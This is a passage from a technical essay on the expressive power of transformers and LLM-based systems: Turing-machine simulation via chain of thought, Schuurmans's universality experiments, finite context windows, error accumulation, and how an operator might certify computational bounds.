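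Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer never stores the whole tape. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the moves to get the head's position, then looks back for the last time the head was there. If the machine wrote a 1 at position 5 in step 12 and next returns there in step 40, attention retrieves the token from step 12.

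They also proved limits in the other direction. A transformer that reads n tokens and generates t makes n + t passes, and each pass looks back over at most n + t positions. An ordinary Turing machine can therefore imitate it in about (n + t)² steps, multiplied by a power of log(n + t). It can also do so in memory proportional to t + log n, by keeping only the generated tokens and recalculating everything else. The results depend on how t grows with the length of the input:

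| Tokens generated | What a suitable transformer can do | What no transformer can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | No known task that becomes possible | A Turing machine with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Follow any finite automaton, or any Turing machine for a number of steps proportional to n | A Turing machine with memory proportional to n |
| A fixed power of n | Solve every problem solvable in polynomial time | The same problems |

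For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10. Ten extra tokens probably do not help a transformer with problems such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. With a million, it can search the network.

The constructions assume that precision grows with log(n + t), that attention spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions and gives none to the rest, that a position can attend to earlier positions but not itself, and that each layer can select some of its numbers before rescaling them. Standard transformers do not quite meet the last two assumptions. The upper limits need only the assumption about precision. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still uses precision that grows in the same way.

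Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their constructions do not show that training would find suitable weights. A certifier can still rely on the upper limits, because they apply to every model of this type, including one that an attacker trained. The constructions show only that no tighter limit can hold for all of these models.

### Running a universal machine on an existing model

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans asked whether an existing language model could act as a universal computer. A deterministic model with a limited input is equivalent to a finite automaton, so he connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that could grow without limit, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

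The pair simulates Neary and Woods's universal Turing machine, which has 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt. A short program fetches the current prompt from memory, inserts the symbol under the simulated head, and sends the text to the model. The model outputs a line of instructions, for example to write a 0, move right and load the prompt for state B. The program carries out those instructions in memory and repeats the cycle.

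There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans tried all 29 with the model's randomness switched off, and every reply was correct. Since every step the machine takes is one of these cases, he concluded that the system could run it forever.

This argument is valid, but the model does little of the work. It picks one of two lines of text according to a symbol, and a printed card with 29 entries could replace it. The memory stores the tape, and the program looks up locations and tracks the head's position. A Turing machine's own table is just as small, and a processor without memory is no more universal than this model, so the universality belongs to the combination, as it does for RPM with its schedule of updates.

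In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini acknowledged that the program's text processing weakened the earlier result, and tried to do without that processing. They used a Lag system, a relative of the tag systems in the proof for Rule 110, which has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, their version reads the first two symbols, adds the matching rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

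A language model can work in the same way if it reads a string through a small window, adds its output to the end of the string, and moves the window along by one symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same 15-state machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and put all the rules in a prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They tested the model by giving it this prompt followed by each rule's pair of symbols, again without randomness. It produced the right output for all 2,027 rules.

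The resulting computer is slow. Each rule reads a symbol and its right-hand neighbour and replaces only the first, so information can travel only to the left. To move the simulated head one place right, the system has to send markers around the whole string many times. On a string of 100 symbols, moving left takes 200 calls to the model and moving right takes 980,400. At one call a second, the move right would take more than 11 days.

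The same paper shows that the system is not universal if every rule adds exactly one symbol, because the string can never get longer. The simulation therefore depends on the 16 rules that add two. The paper also shows that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each word from the previous three, can replace the language model and still simulate any Turing machine by reading and writing the same kind of string. Something outside the model has to store the string, move the window and supply the list of rules at every step, although Schuurmans and colleagues describe their result as universal computation "without external intervention".

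### A prompt as a program

Both demonstrations used particular prompts to run a particular machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that there is a single transformer, with fixed, finite weights, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input.

Their prompts are programs for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move a head, write a symbol, halt, or jump to another instruction if the symbol under a head is 0 (or 1). The transformer runs the program by writing a record of its steps, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. If a Turing machine takes t steps, the transformer needs at most on the order of t log t tokens, so for a million steps the overhead is a factor of about 20, ignoring constants.

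Qiu and colleagues also address the possibility that the encoder does the computation itself. Turning the input into tokens takes time proportional to the input's length, and reading the answer takes time proportional to the answer's length. Many functions take much longer than that to compute, so the transformer has to do the rest of the computation.

The theorem concerns a hand-designed transformer. It assumes exact arithmetic, and the number of bits needed grows with log(n + t), so it does not show that any model on sale can follow every such prompt. But because the prompt may supply the program, the theorem does rule out the safety argument that a model with fixed weights can perform only a fixed range of computations.

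### Finite windows

Real models have fixed precision and a limit, called the context window, on how many tokens they can read at once. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) addresses the first limit by proving that transformers with a constant number of bits can, in effect, use the window as a Turing machine's tape. If the window has length s, and s is at least the length of the input, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s.

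That construction needs a number of tokens proportional to s for every step of the machine. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number to s^c, where c can be as small as one likes if the transformer has enough layers and attention heads. For a window of a million tokens and c = 0.1, the number of tokens per step falls from around a million to about 4, ignoring constant factors.

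The window still has to grow with the problem. A model with a window of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 has at most about 10^18,338 possible full windows. If it uses no randomness and computes each token from only the most recent 4,096, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself.

The usual answer to the objection that real computers have finite memory is to imagine adding more. This works for a laptop, because one can add storage without changing the processor. It works less well for a transformer, because the context window is part of the model. Cui, Wei and He (2026) apply this point to much of the literature in *Position*. They argue that a proof that lets the window or the precision grow describes a family of different models and does not show that any one of them is Turing-complete.

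They propose to analyse a deployed system as a fixed model together with a context manager, the software that decides which tokens the model sees next. The choice of manager then determines what the system can compute:

- Some managers ask the model for a summary when the window is full and replace the older text with it. Several coding assistants offer a command for this. The system is like someone who reads a long book once and may keep only a single page of notes, so its working memory is constant however long the input is.
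- A manager can instead slide the window along the text and add each new token to the end. The text keeps its original length, so the system has memory proportional to the input. This agrees with the result about Lag systems whose rules add only one symbol.
- If the manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model does.

Cui and colleagues are right that a claim about "transformers" often depends on unmentioned software. Their classification also gives a certifier a specific component to inspect, the context manager. It is ordinary code, usually much shorter and easier to read than a model's weights, and a developer can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model.

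### Errors in long computations

Language models make mistakes, and a longer computation is more likely to contain one. If each call independently has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of completing the 980,400 calls for one move to the right without an error is about 38%. If the error rate is one in 10,000, the chance is less than 1 in 10^42.

The two demonstrations avoid this problem by switching off randomness and testing every case that can occur. If the same prompt always gets the same reply, a case that worked once will always work. This guarantee holds only while the operator runs exactly the same model in the same way, and it does not cover ordinary use, where prompts are too varied to test them all.

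Schuurmans reported that his model's behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if, then, else". It would be unwise for a certifier to treat such failures as a limit on what a model can compute, because an attacker can look for a prompt that works, repeat calls and compare the answers. Error rates also change from one model to the next. The model in the 2023 paper handled 29 cases, and within two years another model had handled 2,027, though the tasks were different.

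### A single pass, a capped generation and a model with tools

An operator can certify three of the four claims about a single pass without inspecting the weights. The pass always ends. In a standard transformer, the amount of work depends on the number of tokens, not their content, so the operator can state the budget in advance. A single pass is also not universal, because TC0 contains only decidable problems.

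Certifying what the answer will be is harder, because nobody can test all 10^18,338 possible windows. But an operator who allows only a short list of prompts could test each one, as Schuurmans did, and certify the replies for that model and that list. The effect of a reply depends on the host, so a single token can approve a payment if the host treats "yes" as approval.

A cap on generated tokens meters computation more accurately than Ethereum's gas does, because the work for each token is predictable. With an input of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 8,000, the model makes at most 10,000 passes, each over at most 10,000 positions, so each attention head in each layer makes at most 100 million comparisons, regardless of the prompt's content.

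A fixed cap on generated tokens keeps the whole generation inside TC0, because 8,000 circuits of fixed depth in a row still have a fixed depth. Qiu and colleagues describe transformers with a constant number of generated tokens as far from Turing-complete. This classification would be true but less informative than the token budget itself, since 8,000 tokens are enough to run a Turing machine for thousands of steps in the constructions above. The budget must also cover the entire run, because a host that keeps sending the output back in new calls can exceed any cap on a single call, as eBPF programs did with timers that restart themselves.

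Once a model can run code, limiting the model's own computation no longer limits what the whole system can compute. A certificate has to be based on limits on the tools and the loop that calls them. An operator can meter the total number of tokens, the running time of every program and the number of calls. The container experiments showed that the tools' permissions need a separate certificate.
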